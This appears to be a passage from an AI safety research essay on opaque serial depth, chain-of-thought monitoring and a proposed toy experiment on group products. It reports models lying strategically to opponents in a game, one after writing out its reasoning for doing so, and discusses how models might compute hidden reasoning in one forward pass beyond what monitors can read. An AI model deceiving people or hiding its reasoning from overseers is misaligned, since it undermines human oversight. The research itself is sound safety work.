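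Architecture is the easiest part for outsiders to measure. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) propose tracking the longest path through a model's computation that does not pass through text rooted in ordinary pretraining. In open-weight models, this depth mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly, but it could jump in designs that pass internal vectors from one token to the next. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, depth in those designs grows in proportion to the number of such steps, and if the model can also store vectors in a lasting memory, neither the number of layers nor the length of the text limits the depth.

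*Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, September 2026) covered reports that OpenAI's Astra model uses recurrent depth, which means running the same layers more than once. OpenAI's chief scientist replied that the company was committed to keeping chains of thought interpretable. Sheffield and colleagues cite the chief scientist as saying that the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

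A factor of two is small compared with what a fully recurrent design would allow, but it matters for tasks that a model can solve by merging. Merrill and Sabharwal's line for A5 implies that going from 24 layers to 48 would multiply the number of elements a network can track by about 32, although this extrapolates well beyond the depths they tested.

### A game of knowledge and lies

A model may need to write its reasoning down even when the task has a shallow solution. In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, Ackerman (2026) tested 28 language models on a game in which two teams of two watch objects go in and out of containers. Players sometimes leave the room and miss what happens until they return. The model may then ask another player for information or tell another player something, true or false, either of which loses half a point. It may also pass without losing any. At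 the end, one player has to name the contents of a container, and a correct answer earns a point.

One of the tasks tests whether the model can detect when it lacks information. Suppose an opponent puts an apple in the box, then the model's character leaves the room while the others stay. The others may have moved the apple, so the character should ask its teammate. If the character never left, it should pass.

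Without a written trace, no model scored notably above 50%, the score for always choosing the same action, and more capable models did no better than weaker ones. With a trace, several recent models matched the human participants. On tasks about what other players knew, the best recent models reached human level even without one.

The self-modelling task needs only one round of lookups and a small table, not serial computation. The model has to find the last time each player entered or left, which a memory unit can do, and then check whether its own character is outside while someone else is inside. Working out what an absent teammate believes takes one more lookup, for the last object that went into the container before the teammate left. So the self-modelling task, which no model solved, looks slightly shallower than the teammate task, which several solved.

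Ackerman's control experiments also suggest that depth is not the main obstacle. When seven of the more capable models got a list of what each player knew instead of the story, their average score on the self-knowledge task rose from 53% to 92%, still without a chain of thought, so they could evidently choose the right action once they had the facts. Models answered correctly only 61.5% of the time when asked directly whether they knew what was in the container, compared with 95% when asked the same question about a teammate. Their difficulty seems to be in applying the rules of the game to themselves. Ackerman does not claim that models are inherently unable to do this without a chain of thought.

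The game also gave models a reason to deceive. Lying to an opponent who knows the truth can be worth half a point, but lying to one who is already wrong gains nothing. Models with a trace lied more often and were far better at choosing when to lie. One wrote in its trace that a false message might lose the other team a point, then sent it. Without a trace, the seven models scored 15% on strategic deception, and giving them the list of what everyone knew raised that only to 29%.

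These results give limited support to monitoring, because the models deceived best when they wrote down their reasoning, where an overseer could read it. But this is behavioural evidence about models from 2024 to 2026, and no theorem prevents a later model from playing the whole game in a single forward pass. Deception also depends on more than ability, since the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lied less than their predecessors.

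### A design for a toy experiment

An experiment that avoids the failures above could use A5 as its main task, with every element equally likely at every position. The control would be A4 × C5, which is solvable and also has 60 possible answers. A second control, addition modulo 60, would show whether the networks had enough training. He et al. needed this check because at 256 elements their training budget was too small even for addition.

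Transformers with 4, 8 and 16 layers would multiply sequences of 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 elements. Four layers is a sensible minimum because the known constant-depth solution for A4 uses four. If each layer merged elements in pairs, these networks could cover 16, 256 and 65,536 elements respectively. On A5, the 4-layer network should therefore fail well before 1,024 elements, while the 16-layer network has enough layers for every length.

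Each network would train in one of three ways:

- without a chain, but with the correct running product as a label at every position;
- with a chain that lists the running products;
- with a chain in half the examples and filler in the other half.

The experimenter would then erase the chains of thought from the networks that write them. The mixed training encourages a network to learn whatever it can do in one pass, because it sometimes has to answer without a chain.

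Training from random weights rarely finds the shallow solution for A4 × C5, so some of the control networks should start close to hand-built weights, as Shakerinava and colleagues did for S3 with a state-space model. To keep the comparison fair, some of the A5 networks should start close to a solution that merges in pairs.

On long inputs, the baseline accuracy is one divided by the size of the class that counting can identify, which is 1/60 for A5, 1/4 for A4 × C5 and 1 for addition. With 10,000 test sequences, the standard error at 1/60 is about 0.13 percentage points, so even a small real advantage would be detectable. With 200 sequences, it is 0.9 points, and a score of 3% could easily be due to chance.

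| Outcome | What it would license |
|---|---|
| Addition fails at some length | no conclusion at that length, because the networks had too little training |
| Without a chain, A5 falls to 1/60 and A4 × C5 to 1/4 | the networks fall back on counting; depth and training remain possible causes |
| Without a chain, A5 falls to 1/60 at a length that grows with depth, and A4 × C5 stays near 1 | depth limits these networks on A5, and the solvable group escapes the limit |
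| Without a chain, A5 stays near 1 at every length tested | the network has enough depth for those lengths; it may never have taken the elements one at a time |
| Erasing the chain sends both groups to 1/60 | the networks relied on their chains; the drop does not separate serial tasks from shallow ones |
| After mixed training, erasing the chain sends only A5 to 1/60 | on A5, the chain did work that these networks could not do in one pass |

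If a four-layer network without a chain of thought correctly computed the product of 1,024 elements of A5, the experimenter should check for a faulty random generator or a leaked answer before questioning the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ. A recurrent network could pass the same test without any such flaw, which would show that it carries the state internally, where someone who reads only its text can't see it.

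To study concealment, the experimenter could use the same products as hints for language models. Each hint would be a long product whose result is the wrong option in a question. Some questions would use products from A5 and others from A4 × C5, with the same wording. The models would have to compute the products reliably with a chain of thought, which Qwen3-32B could not do even for four elements. The experimenter would also have to measure how often the models compute them correctly without a chain of thought.

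If models silently followed hints they could decode in one forward pass and wrote out their work only for hints they couldn't, they would be writing it out because they had to. If they wrote out their work for both kinds of hint, they would be doing so out of habit, which further training could remove.
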